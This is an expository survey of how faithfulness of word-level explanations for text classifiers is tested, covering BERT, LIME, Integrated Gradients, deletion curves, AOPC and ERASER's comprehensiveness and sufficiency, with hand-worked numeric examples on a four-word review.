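# Deletion-Curve Tests of Text Explanations: LIME, Integrated Gradients and Attention Rollout Compared

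## What it means for a word-level explanation to be faithful

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories. LIME, Integrated Gradients and attention rollout explain a classifier's answer by giving each word in the text a score for how much it contributed. These scores are faithful if they reflect what the classifier actually used to reach its answer. Researchers often test this with a deletion curve, in which they remove the highest-scored words first and record how fast the classifier's confidence falls.

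### Text classifiers and BERT

A text classifier assigns a text a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Most examples below come from sentiment classification, where the classes are positive, negative and sometimes neutral. A preliminary step splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, for the classifier to work on. In their paper on *ferret*, a software library for comparing explanation methods, Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022) ran a sentiment classifier on the seven-token sentence "Great movie for a great nap!" The classifier gave probabilities of 0.92 for positive, 0.06 for neutral and 0.01 for negative. Most people would read the sentence as a joke at the film's expense, so the classifier got it wrong.

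Many of the classifiers in this literature are transformer encoders, a type of neural network. The best known is BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. For each input token, it looks up an embedding, a list of numbers representing the token (768 in the smaller of the two original versions), and adds numbers that encode the token's position. These lists, or vectors, pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller version and 24 in the larger.

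In every layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from all the other tokens to each token's vector. The layer computes an attention weight for every pair of tokens. Each token's weights add up to 1 and determine how much information its vector receives from each token in the text. The smaller BERT has 12 separate sets of weights in each of its 12 layers, so it produces 144 tables of attention weights for a single sentence.

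BERT also places an extra token, CLS (short for "classification"), in front of every text. This token stands for no word, and its vector after the last layer, C, serves as a summary of the text. A small classifier added on top multiplies C by a matrix W with one row per class and converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1, written softmax(CWᵀ). BERT first learns from large amounts of unlabelled text by guessing hidden words. A second round of training, fine-tuning, then adjusts all its parameters on labelled examples of the task. In generative models such as GPT-4, by contrast, each token takes in information only from the tokens before it (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Transparent AI*).

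Five sets of labelled English text recur in the tests: SST-2, IMDB, Yelp, Amazon and AG News. SST-2 contains single sentences from film reviews, which average 19 tokens according to Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*. IMDB contains whole film reviews, which average 231 tokens. The other three sets come from *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015). Yelp and Amazon contain customer reviews marked positive or negative. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2016) lists 560,000 training examples for Yelp and 3.6 million for Amazon. AG News has 120,000 training items sorted into four news topics.

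### Attributions

An attribution is a list of scores, one per token, for a single prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as a vector φ(f, x) that distributes credit or blame for the prediction f(x) among the parts of the input x. The methods compared here are post-hoc, meaning that they compute scores from a trained model without changing it.

Attanasio and colleagues computed attributions for the nap sentence with several methods. A positive score means the token pushed the classifier towards "positive". SHAP, listed in the table with LIME and Integrated Gradients, averages a word's effect over different combinations of the other words.

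| Token | SHAP | LIME | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, multiplied by the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.35 | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| movie | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| for | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.17 |
| a | 0.06 | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.15 |
| great | 0.35 | −0.24 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| nap | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.03 | −0.24 |
| ! | 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.03 | −0.10 |

All four columns describe the same network and the same seven tokens, but their attributions differ. In the SHAP column, the two occurrences of "great" account for most of the positive prediction. In the LIME column, "nap" counts most in favour of that prediction and the second "great" counts most against it. Even the two versions of Integrated Gradients differ on "nap".

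Disagreement on this scale is common. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical orderings. Anyone using an attribution therefore needs a reason to choose one method over another.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction, from its plausibility, or how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either property without the other. Most readers would pick the SHAP column because "great" is a positive word and the prediction was positive, but Jacovi and Goldberg warn against choosing on that ground.

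The two differ most clearly when a model relies on the wrong words. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) trained a simple classifier on film reviews and found that "spielberg" had a high positive weight, alongside "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". Steven Spielberg's films tend to get good reviews, so his name correlates with the positive label in the training data but isn't a reason for it. Wang and Culotta call such words spurious. The name of the action-film actor Steven Seagal likewise had a larger negative weight than "failure".

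Larger networks also rely on spurious words. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) looked for such words in BERT classifiers in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*. In one example, a classifier correctly rated a complaint about a container that let bread go stale and moldy as negative, but the rating flipped to positive when they changed one "bread" to "loaf". A faithful explanation of the original prediction would have to give "bread" a high score. That would look like an error to a reader, since the word is neither praise nor blame. An explanation that highlighted "stale" and "moldy" would look right but hide the classifier's reliance on "bread".

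The harm done by hiding a model's actual reasons depends on how the explanation is used. Ravuru and Srivastava studied a BERT classifier for toxic comments and had a language model rewrite comments to remove particular cues. Removing religious, racial or sexual-orientation terms lowered the predicted probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 percentage points. (The rewriting often removed several cues at once, so these figures are upper limits for each kind of term.) Someone auditing that classifier needs an explanation that ranks the identity terms near the top, even if that ranking looks bad. In the United States, a lender that turns down an applicant has to state its principal reasons, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the law requires those reasons to reflect the actual basis of the decision.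 Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who is shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that the model never used, and they think this may be the worst outcome.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's opinions of an explanation should play no part in testing its faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because they would need to understand the model already, and then they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the model when punctuation was highlighted, and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing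 to do with how the model worked.

It is easy to judge an explanation's faithfulness by how plausible it looks. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compares Integrated Gradients, attention rollout and SHAP on SST-2 sentences, using DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. Kancharla lists faithfulness and human interpretability as separate criteria, but defines faithfulness as the extent to which highlighted tokens match "features that plausibly influence the model's prediction", which leaves the person looking at the chart to decide what is plausible. Kancharla credits Integrated Gradients, which highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging", with high faithfulness, and rates attention rollout lower, as it put much of its weight on the CLS token, stopwords and punctuation.

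Kancharla reports no deletion test or other measurement of how changing the highlighted words affects the prediction. The ranking may still be correct. But if DistilBERT did rely on punctuation in some of those sentences, a faithful explanation would have to show that, and it would score lower under this definition for doing so. Kancharla lists among the study's limitations that an intuitive-looking explanation need not reflect the model's reasoning, a concession that undercuts the ratings.

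El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, treated the two properties separately. They used a BERT model for European Court of Human Rights judgments and measured faithfulness by masking tokens and recording the change in the prediction. When they changed how the model was trained, its SHAP explanations got worse on one of their two measures in all five training runs, while its classification performance stayed the same. A reader checking whether the highlighted words seemed sensible could easily have missed the decline.

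### The missing answer key

The true attribution is available for logistic regression on word counts, the classifier Wang and Culotta used. It multiplies the count of each word by a learned coefficient, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. Removing one "spielberg" from a review lowers the sum by exactly the coefficient of "spielberg", whatever the other words are. Because the coefficients define the model, anyone can check an explanation against them.

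A transformer has nothing comparable, because the effect of each token depends on the others. Suppose a network scores the text "not good" at −2, "good" alone at +2, "not" alone at −0.5 and an empty text at 0. Deleting "good" from "not good" moves the score from −2 to −0.5, which gives "good" a contribution of −1.5. Adding "good" to the empty text moves the score from 0 to +2, which gives it a contribution of +2. SHAP averages the two to get +0.25. Even with full knowledge of the network, the contribution of "good" has no single value until someone chooses which texts to compare. Sarpong and Commey hold that every attribution method involves some such choice, and therefore rests on assumptions.

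The training data cannot show which words a model relies on either. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and the closely related RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. In the data, the odds of a contradiction were ten times higher when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", but their test did not find that either model relied on this pattern. Three other patterns affected BERT's predictions but not RoBERTa's, although both models were trained on the same examples.

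Researchers therefore measure faithfulness by proxy. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) makes a similar point about the written reasoning of language models, which has no gold metric for faithfulness because there is no ground truth for how the model reasoned. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against yes-or-no verdicts, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information, and it is always possible to find an input on which it fails. They call for measures of degree, which might show that a method is faithful enough for one task or group of inputs but not for another.

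The usual proxy for faithfulness is to change the input and check whether the prediction changes as the scores imply. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires that the scores predict the effects of these changes to within some tolerance, and that the changes be of a kind found in the model's training data. A test can meet the first condition and fail the second, since a classifier trained on whole sentences may respond oddly to a sentence with words missing.

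Reasonable tests can also contradict each other. Suppose a review contains both "great" and "wonderful", and either word alone is enough for the classifier to predict "positive". Keeping only "great" preserves the prediction, which suggests that the word deserves a high score. Deleting only "great" also preserves the prediction, which suggests that it deserves a low one. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two types of test can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that neither test is mistaken, because the general idea of faithfulness doesn't specify which comparison matters, and that whoever runs the test has to justify the choice.

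Attanasio and colleagues used deletion to test explanations of the nap sentence. They ignored tokens with negative scores, deleted growing shares of the rest, starting with the highest-scoring, and averaged the fall in the probability of "positive". The average fall was 0.41 for SHAP and 0.01 for LIME, which supports the suspicion that "great" drove the prediction. Integrated Gradients multiplied by the input got 0.00, but it gave all seven tokens negative scores. There was therefore nothing to delete, and the zero is not evidence about whether the method ranked the tokens correctly.

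## 2015 to 2020: Deletion curves move from images to text

The deletion test that Attanasio and colleagues ran on the nap sentence began as a check on explanations of images. An image explanation is usually a heatmap, which scores each pixel's contribution to the classifier's answer. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers developed a way to test heatmaps by destroying the highest-scored pixels first, adapted the test to words, and defined most of the measures used today.

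### Pixel flipping and the area over the curve

The idea behind deletion curves goes back to the 2015 paper *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes a classifier's output backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs as positive or negative scores. In one test, the researchers scored every pixel in images of the handwritten digit 3 for the wrong answer "8", then flipped the pixels with the most negative scores. Partway through, the classifier began to classify the 3s as 8s, which showed that the negative scores had marked the pixels that distinguished a 3 from an 8.

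Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned pixel flipping into a general test for colour photographs. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the squares by their heatmap scores, and overwrote them with random pixel values, in an order they called "most relevant first". After each square, they recorded the classifier's score for the class it had originally predicted. If the heatmap ranks the important regions highest, this score drops steeply at the start. They therefore measured the area between the starting score and the falling curve, called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

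The procedure carries over to text with tokens in place of squares:

1. Run the classifier on the full text. Note the predicted class and its probability, p₀.
2. Use the explanation method to score every token for that class.
3. Rank the tokens from the highest score to the lowest.
4. Remove the top token, run the classifier again, and record the new probability of the same class, p₁. Remove the next token as well to get p₂, and continue until all N tokens have gone.
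5. Average the falls in probability over the N steps, then average the results over all the texts.

Plotting the probabilities against the share of tokens removed gives the deletion curve. For a single text, the average in step 5 is

AOPC = (1/N) × [(p₀ − p₁) + (p₀ − p₂) + … + (p₀ − p_N)]

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses this version. Samek and colleagues divided by N + 1 because they counted the untouched image as a step. That step adds nothing to the sum, so their version multiplies the score by N/(N + 1). The reduction is slight for long inputs but is a fifth for a text of four words, and it makes AOPC values from different papers hard to compare.

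Samek and colleagues tested LRP and two other methods on 5,040 images from each of three photo collections, overwriting the 100 squares each method ranked highest, or 15.7% of each image. They also overwrote squares in random order, as a baseline with no information about which squares mattered. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections. Sensitivity analysis, which scores a pixel by how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in it, did worse than random order on one of them. The classifier had learned from a different collection, and Samek and colleagues suspected that its reactions to tiny changes were unreliable on unfamiliar photographs. Overwriting the pixels that sensitivity analysis ranked highest still lowered the classifier's score, so without the random baseline the method might have seemed modestly successful.

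### A worked example with four words

A classifier simple enough to compute by hand shows what AOPC rewards. The text is "dull plot brilliant acting". The classifier adds the weights of the words present: 3 for "brilliant", 1 for "acting", −1 for "dull" and 0 for "plot". It then converts the sum z into the probability of "positive" with the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The full text has a sum of 3 and a probability of 0.953.

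Since the weights are the true contributions, a perfectly faithful explanation ranks the words as brilliant, acting, plot, dull.

| Step | Word removed | Words left | Sum | Probability | Fall from 0.953 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | dull plot brilliant acting | 3 | 0.953 | 0 |
| 1 | brilliant | dull plot acting | 0 | 0.500 | 0.453 |
| 2 | acting | dull plot | −1 | 0.269 | 0.684 |
| 3 | plot | dull | −1 | 0.269 | 0.684 |
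| 4 | dull | none | 0 | 0.500 | 0.453 |

The four falls add up to 2.272 before rounding, and dividing by four gives an AOPC of 0.568. No other order of these four words scores higher.

If an explanation method gives only the size of each contribution, without its sign, "acting" and "dull" tie at 1. If the tester breaks the tie by position in the text, the order becomes brilliant, dull, acting, plot.

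| Step | Word removed | Words left | Sum | Probability | Fall from 0.953 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | brilliant | dull plot acting | 0 | 0.500 | 0.453 |
| 2 | dull | plot acting | 1 | 0.731 | 0.222 |
| 3 | acting | plot | 0 | 0.500 | 0.453 |
| 4 | plot | none | 0 | 0.500 | 0.453 |

The AOPC drops to 0.395. At step 2 the tester removes "dull", which was lowering the probability, so the probability rises from 0.500 to 0.731 when it should have fallen to 0.269. This step accounts for two thirds of the lost score. The remaining third comes from step 3, because "dull" stays deleted and no other word can bring the probability below 0.5 when "acting" is removed. Breaking the tie the other way, so that "acting" is removed before "dull", gives 0.510, still below the score for the signed ranking. The sizes were correct in both cases, since "dull" matters to this classifier as much as "acting"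 does, but AOPC is high only when the top-ranked words support the prediction.

An explanation that puts "plot" first and "brilliant" third does worse.

| Step | Word removed | Words left | Sum | Probability | Fall from 0.953 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plot | dull brilliant acting | 3 | 0.953 | 0.000 |
| 2 | acting | dull brilliant | 2 | 0.881 | 0.072 |
| 3 | brilliant | dull | −1 | 0.269 | 0.684 |
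| 4 | dull | none | 0 | 0.500 | 0.453 |

Its AOPC is 0.302. Taken alone, the number might look respectable, since the probability fell by 30 percentage points on average. But any order brings the probability down to 0.500 in the end, because the words run out. The average over all 24 possible orders shows how much of the fall comes free:

- With one word gone, the probability is 0.500, 0.881, 0.953 or 0.982, depending on whether the missing word is "brilliant", "acting", "plot" or "dull". The average is 0.829, a fall of 0.124.
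- With two words gone, the six possible pairs that remain have probabilities of 0.982, 0.953, 0.881, 0.731, 0.500 and 0.269. The average is 0.719, a fall of 0.233.
- With three gone, the one remaining word gives 0.953, 0.731, 0.500 or 0.269. The average is 0.613, a fall of 0.339.
- With all four gone, the probability is 0.500, a fall of 0.453.

These falls average 0.287, so the explanation that ranks "plot" first beats chance by only 0.015, and ten of the 24 orders score higher. A single random order is an unreliable baseline because it can score anywhere from 0.098 to 0.568, so testers average over several.

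The lowest score, 0.098, comes from reversing the faithful ranking, so that the words are removed in the order dull, plot, acting, brilliant. Researchers call this order "least relevant first". With a good explanation, the probability stays high for as long as possible as words are removed this way, and here it runs 0.982, 0.982, 0.953 and 0.500. Removing words in both directions checks both ends of a ranking, and researchers sometimes use the gap between the two scores, here 0.470, as a separate measure.

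### Word deletion in documents

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, brought the test to text. Their classifier, a convolutional network that looks for patterns in pairs of neighbouring words, sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics with about 80% accuracy. They scored each word's relevance to the post's true topic, and deleted words by replacing the numbers representing them with zeros. They recorded the classifier's accuracy over the 4,963 test posts of at least 100 words, whereas Samek and colleagues had recorded a classifier's score for a class.

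They ran the test in two directions. For posts that the classifier had got right, they deleted the highest-scored words first and watched accuracy fall. For posts it had got wrong, they deleted the lowest-scored words first, and accuracy should rise if those words were misleading the classifier. Deleting by LRP score gave the steepest curve in both directions. Sensitivity analysis had more effect than random deletion on the first set of posts but less on the second.

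The four-word example explains the split result. Sensitivity analysis squares its scores, so they are never negative. Its lowest-scored words are therefore neutral ones like "plot", rather than words like "dull" that oppose the prediction. Deleting neutral words changes very little, whereas random deletion sometimes removes an influential word. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) reports the same pattern and traces it to scores at or near zero. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) also found sensitivity analysis worse than random deletion in one of its two tests, on a network that processes sentences word by word.

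Deletion can produce explanations as well as test them. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) proposed erasing words, individual numbers in their vectors or hidden units of the network, and measuring the importance of each by the change in the classifier's decision. Scoring each word by the effect of deleting it alone, usually called word omission, became a standard alternative to other explanation methods. It has an advantage in deletion tests because the first step of the test repeats the operation that produced the score.

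Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, explained the predicted class, which removed the need for correct labels. Nguyen measured AOPC over the first ten words deleted and the switching point, which is the share of a document's words that must be deleted before the predicted label changes. The study tested two classifiers on film reviews and newsgroup posts. One was logistic regression, whose word contributions are known, so Nguyen could calculate the score that a correct ranking would get.

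On film reviews, the correct ranking had an AOPC of 0.372 and a switching point of 4.5%. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. With 5,000 copies per review, its ranking had an AOPC of 0.369 and a switching point of 4.7%, and with 500 copies, 0.317 and 17.5%. Random deletion had an AOPC of 0.007 and changed the label only after 66% of the words were removed. Both measures therefore put good, mediocre and uninformative rankings in the right order, at least for a classifier in which words don't interact.

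Nguyen also replaced some of the ten highest-scored words in good explanations with random ones, and AOPC fell even when the damage was only partial. For a neural network on film reviews, it dropped from 0.263 with no replacements to 0.149 with four and 0.041 with eight.

A crowdsourcing experiment gave more mixed results. Workers saw a document with the top words highlighted and guessed the classifier's output, whether or not they agreed with it. On film reviews they guessed correctly 52% of the time with random highlighting and 85% with LIME at 5,000 copies. But for individual explanations, the correlation between AOPC and the share of correct guesses was only 0.15 to 0.37, and it was slightly negative for newsgroup posts that the classifier had correctly assigned to its positive class.

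One email from an atheism newsgroup shows that an explanation can be faithful to a classifier without being plausible to people. The highlighted words included "thank", "discussions" and "seminary", all of which were more common in the Christianity newsgroup. The classifier confidently chose Christianity, and deleting a few of these words changed its answer. Most readers saw nothing religious in words like "thank" and guessed atheism. The explanation passed the deletion test but failed with these readers because the classifier relied on odd cues.

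### Deletion AUC and its relation to AOPC

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, popularised the other common summary of the curve, the area under it (AUC). RISE is itself an explanation method for images, and they wanted to compare it with others without relying on human-drawn boxes around objects, since a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it. They plotted the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels removed, and a lower AUC indicates a better explanation. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) had already used an area of this kind to compare variants of LRP.

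For text, with one token removed at a time, the area is roughly the average height of the curve:

deletion AUC = (1/N) × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)

AOPC is the average distance from the starting level down to the same curve, so the two convert directly:

AOPC = p₀ − deletion AUC

In the four-word example, the faithful ranking has a deletion AUC of (0.500 + 0.269 + 0.269 + 0.500)/4 = 0.384. Subtracting this from 0.953 gives the AOPC of 0.568, apart from rounding. Some software joins the points with straight lines and adds up the trapezoids underneath. This makes the area larger by (p₀ − p_N)/2N, which has to be added back when converting to AOPC. The trapezoid AUC for the example is 0.441.

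For a given classifier and text, every ranking starts at the same p₀ and ends at the same empty text. AOPC and deletion AUC therefore always agree on which explanation method is better, and a paper that reports both as separate evidence has in effect counted one result twice. They part ways when the classifiers differ. A hesitant classifier with p₀ = 0.6 gets a low deletion AUC, which looks good, and a low AOPC, which looks bad, whatever the quality of the explanation. (Edin and colleagues proposed a normalised AOPC to deal with differences between models.)

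Petsiuk and colleagues paired deletion with insertion, which starts from an empty image and adds the highest-scored pixels first. A good explanation makes the probability rise quickly, so a larger area under the curve is better. Inserting the top three tokens of ten produces the same text as deleting the bottom seven. An insertion curve is therefore a least-relevant-first deletion curve read backwards, if both use the same replacement for missing content. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) likewise treats the two pairs of measures as convertible.

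Petsiuk and colleagues used different replacements for deletion and insertion. For deletion they painted pixels a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion they started from a blurred picture, because an oval patch of image on a plain canvas might look like a balloon. The curve therefore depends on what fills the missing pixels as well as on how the pixels are ranked, and the same problem arises with text.

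### ERASER: comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave text researchers a shared benchmark. It contains seven datasets, ranging from sentence pairs of about 16 tokens to medical articles of nearly 5,000, and in all of them people had marked the passages that justify the correct answer. DeYoung and colleagues compared explanations with these passages to measure plausibility. To measure faithfulness, they defined two quantities for the top k tokens of a ranking:

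comprehensiveness = p₀ − pₖ, where pₖ is the probability without the top k tokens

sufficiency = p₀ − qₖ, where qₖ is the probability with only the top k tokens

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the tokens the classifier relied on should lower the probability of its prediction, and sufficiency should be low, because the top tokens alone should support nearly the same prediction. Either score can be negative. In the four-word example, keeping only "brilliant acting" raises the probability to 0.982, so sufficiency is −0.029.

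DeYoung and colleagues offered two ways to choose k. One sets it to the average number of tokens that people marked in the dataset. The other, which became the standard, removes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averages the results. They called this average AOPC, the same name as Samek's measure, but the two differ. Four of the five cuts remove 20% of the tokens or fewer, so the score depends mainly on the top of the ranking. The steps are also uneven, so the formula that converts AOPC to deletion AUC fails. In short texts, a cut can be smaller than one token. For example, 1% of a 16-token sentence pair is 0.16 tokens, so the result depends on how the software rounds.

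Sufficiency is closely related to removing the least relevant tokens first, since keeping the top 20% of tokens means removing the bottom 80%. Edin and colleagues define sufficiency as the AOPC of the reversed ranking, which gives 0.098 on the four-word example.

DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rankings, averaged over ten runs. Three of their datasets show why this was necessary. (The attention scores in the table come from an extra attention layer on top of the main network, and are not attention rollout.)

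| Dataset | Measure | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Comprehensiveness | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Film reviews | Sufficiency | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | Comprehensiveness | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | Sufficiency | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |
| Evidence Inference (medical articles) | Comprehensiveness | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
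| Evidence Inference (medical articles) | Sufficiency | −0.023 | −0.138 | −0.128 | −0.026 |

The classifier for the medical articles was poor, and its probability hardly changed whichever words DeYoung and colleagues removed. Random rankings therefore have a sufficiency of −0.026 on these articles, which would be an excellent score on film reviews. On the sentence pairs, attention has a worse sufficiency than random rankings. LIME has the best comprehensiveness on film reviews and sentence pairs by a clear margin, but on the medical articles it barely differs from random rankings. On film reviews, attention agreed better than LIME with the passages that people had marked, so the most plausible scores were again not the most faithful.

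### Label flips and log ratios

Some tests record only whether the predicted label changes. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) set the largest attention weight in a network to zero, checked whether the decision flipped, and did the same with a randomly chosen weight for comparison. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) removed the tokens themselves, and reported the average fraction that had to go before the label changed. This is Nguyen's switching point under another name:

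decision-flip fraction = (smallest k at which the predicted label changes) / N

A lower score is better. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) assigns a score of 1 if the label never changes. The measure needs no probabilities, so it works on classifiers that return only a label. It can take many runs of the classifier, because the number of deletions needed to change the label isn't known in advance. Comprehensiveness with ERASER's cuts takes at most five runs.

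The log-odds score (LOdds) compares probabilities by ratio. For M texts, with the top k tokens removed from each,

LOdds = (1/M) × [the sum over all texts of log(pₖ/p₀)]

A more negative score is better. Despite its name, the score uses the log of a ratio of probabilities, not of odds, p/(1 − p). A fall from 0.10 to 0.05 counts as much as a fall from 0.90 to 0.45, so a few texts with tiny probabilities after removal can dominate the average.

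The table shows these measures for the three rankings of "dull plot brilliant acting", with k = 2 where a measure needs a cut-off. A probability of exactly 0.5 does not count as a flip.

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | LOdds | Decision-flip fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant, acting, plot, dull | 0.684 | −0.029 | −1.265 | 0.50 |
| brilliant, dull, acting, plot | 0.222 | 0.072 | −0.265 | 1.00 |
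| plot, acting, brilliant, dull | 0.072 | 0.222 | −0.078 | 0.75 |

The faithful ranking does best on all four measures. The order of the other two depends on the measure, because when "dull" is removed early, the probability never falls below 0.5 and the label never flips. Researchers later studied such conflicts between measures in their own right.

### What the tester has to choose

Shanklin and colleagues describe tests in this family by three components: which altered inputs the tester compares with the original, which responses count as favourable, and how the tester combines the responses into one number. The five studies that shaped the deletion test differed on all three.

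| Study | What they removed | How they removed it | Class explained | What they recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samek and colleagues | First 100 squares of pixels | Random pixel values | Predicted | Score for the class |
| Arras and colleagues | One word after another | Word vector set to zero | True | Accuracy |
| Nguyen | First ten words, or words until the label changed | Deleted from the text | Predicted | Probability and label |
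| Petsiuk and colleagues | Growing fractions of pixels | Constant colour | Predicted | Probability |
| DeYoung and colleagues | Top 1% to 50% of tokens | Deleted from the text | Predicted | Probability |

The removal operator makes no difference in the four-word example because a missing word adds nothing to the sum. In BERT, deleting a word shifts every later token, while replacing it with a mask token keeps the positions but inserts a symbol that ordinary text doesn't contain. Edin and colleagues used mask tokens where they could, and an end-of-text token for GPT-2, which has no mask. In the software toolkit *EvalxNLP*, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) kept curves based on masking or dropping the top tokens but replaced ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency with "soft" versions that only partly erase each token. All these operators can create out-of-distribution inputs, which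 may account for part of the fall in probability.

The choice of step size depends mostly on compute. Removing one token at a time from an average IMDB review takes 231 runs of the classifier for each explanation, compared with five for ERASER's cuts. Larger steps hide the ranking of tokens within each step. If a tester removes the top two words together, the rankings "brilliant, acting" and "acting, brilliant" get the same score.

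The tester must also decide whether to remove whole words or the pieces into which BERT splits them. Removing one piece of a long word leaves a fragment that may have a different meaning or none. To remove the whole word, the tester must first combine the scores of its pieces, and adding them up, unlike averaging, favours words with many pieces. Arras and colleagues faced a similar problem because LRP gave them 300 scores per word, one for each number in the word's vector, which they added up.

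Explaining the true class changes the results only when the classifier is wrong. Suppose the writer of "dull plot brilliant acting" meant it as a negative review. The probability of "negative" starts at 0.047, so removing the words that support it can barely lower it and would reveal little. Removing the words that oppose it is more informative. The probability rises to 0.500 without "brilliant" and to 0.731 without "acting" as well, which corrects the mistake. Arras and colleagues therefore reversed the order for misclassified posts. A tester needs the true labels to do this, and most later studies explain the predicted class.

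Whether to record probabilities or log-odds matters most when the classifier is confident. Removing "acting" always lowers the log-odds by 1, but it lowers the probability by 0.072 when "brilliant" is still there and by 0.231 when it isn't, because the sigmoid curve is flat near its top. Nguyen found that a neural network's more confident predictions on film reviews had lower AOPCs, with a rank correlation of about −0.87 for the better explanation methods. An average AOPC therefore depends on the classifier's confidence as well as the quality of the explanations, so it is only safe to compare averages from the same classifier and the same texts.

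Finally, the tester has to decide how to treat positive and negative scores. Ranking tokens by signed score suits a test that measures how far the model's output for the predicted class falls. Leaving out negatively scored tokens, as Attanasio and colleagues did, can leave nothing to delete. This choice isn't available with every explanation method. Attention weights, for instance, are never negative, so a ranking built from them alone can't show that "brilliant" supports the prediction and "dull" opposes it.

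## 2016 to 2020: How LIME, Integrated Gradients and attention rollout score words

A deletion curve can test any ranking of words. LIME builds its ranking from the classifier's predictions on altered copies of the text, Integrated Gradients from the slope of the classifier's output, and attention rollout from the attention weights inside a transformer. These differences determine whether a method can give negative scores, how much computing it needs, and how closely it resembles the deletion test.

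### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) as a way to explain any classifier without looking inside it. A complicated classifier may behave almost like a simple one when the text changes only a little. LIME therefore approximates the classifier around one text with a linear model, which gives each word a fixed coefficient, and reports the coefficients as scores. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the steps in the standard software:

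1. List the d distinct words of the text.
2. Draw a random number s between 1 and d, choose s of the words at random, and delete every occurrence of them. Repeat until there are 5,000 altered copies.
3. Run the classifier on each copy and record the probability of the class to be explained.
4. Give each copy a weight, which shrinks as more words go missing.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from the words present, with heavier copies counting for more.
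6. Report each word's coefficient.

The weight in step 4 is

π = exp(−D²/2ν²), where D = 1 − √(1 − s/d)

D measures the distance between the copy and the original, and ν is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight shrinks with distance. Step 5 chooses the coefficients β that minimise

the sum over all copies of π × (y − β₀ − β₁z₁ − … − β_d z_d)²

where y is the classifier's probability for the copy and z_j is 1 if word j is present and 0 if it is missing. The software adds a small penalty on large coefficients, which makes little difference with 5,000 copies.

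Ribeiro and colleagues also limited each explanation to K words, ten in their experiments, so that people could read it. They selected the K words with a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, then fitted the linear model to those words alone. All other words tie at a score of zero, so a tester who wants a deletion curve to cover more than ten words has to raise K.

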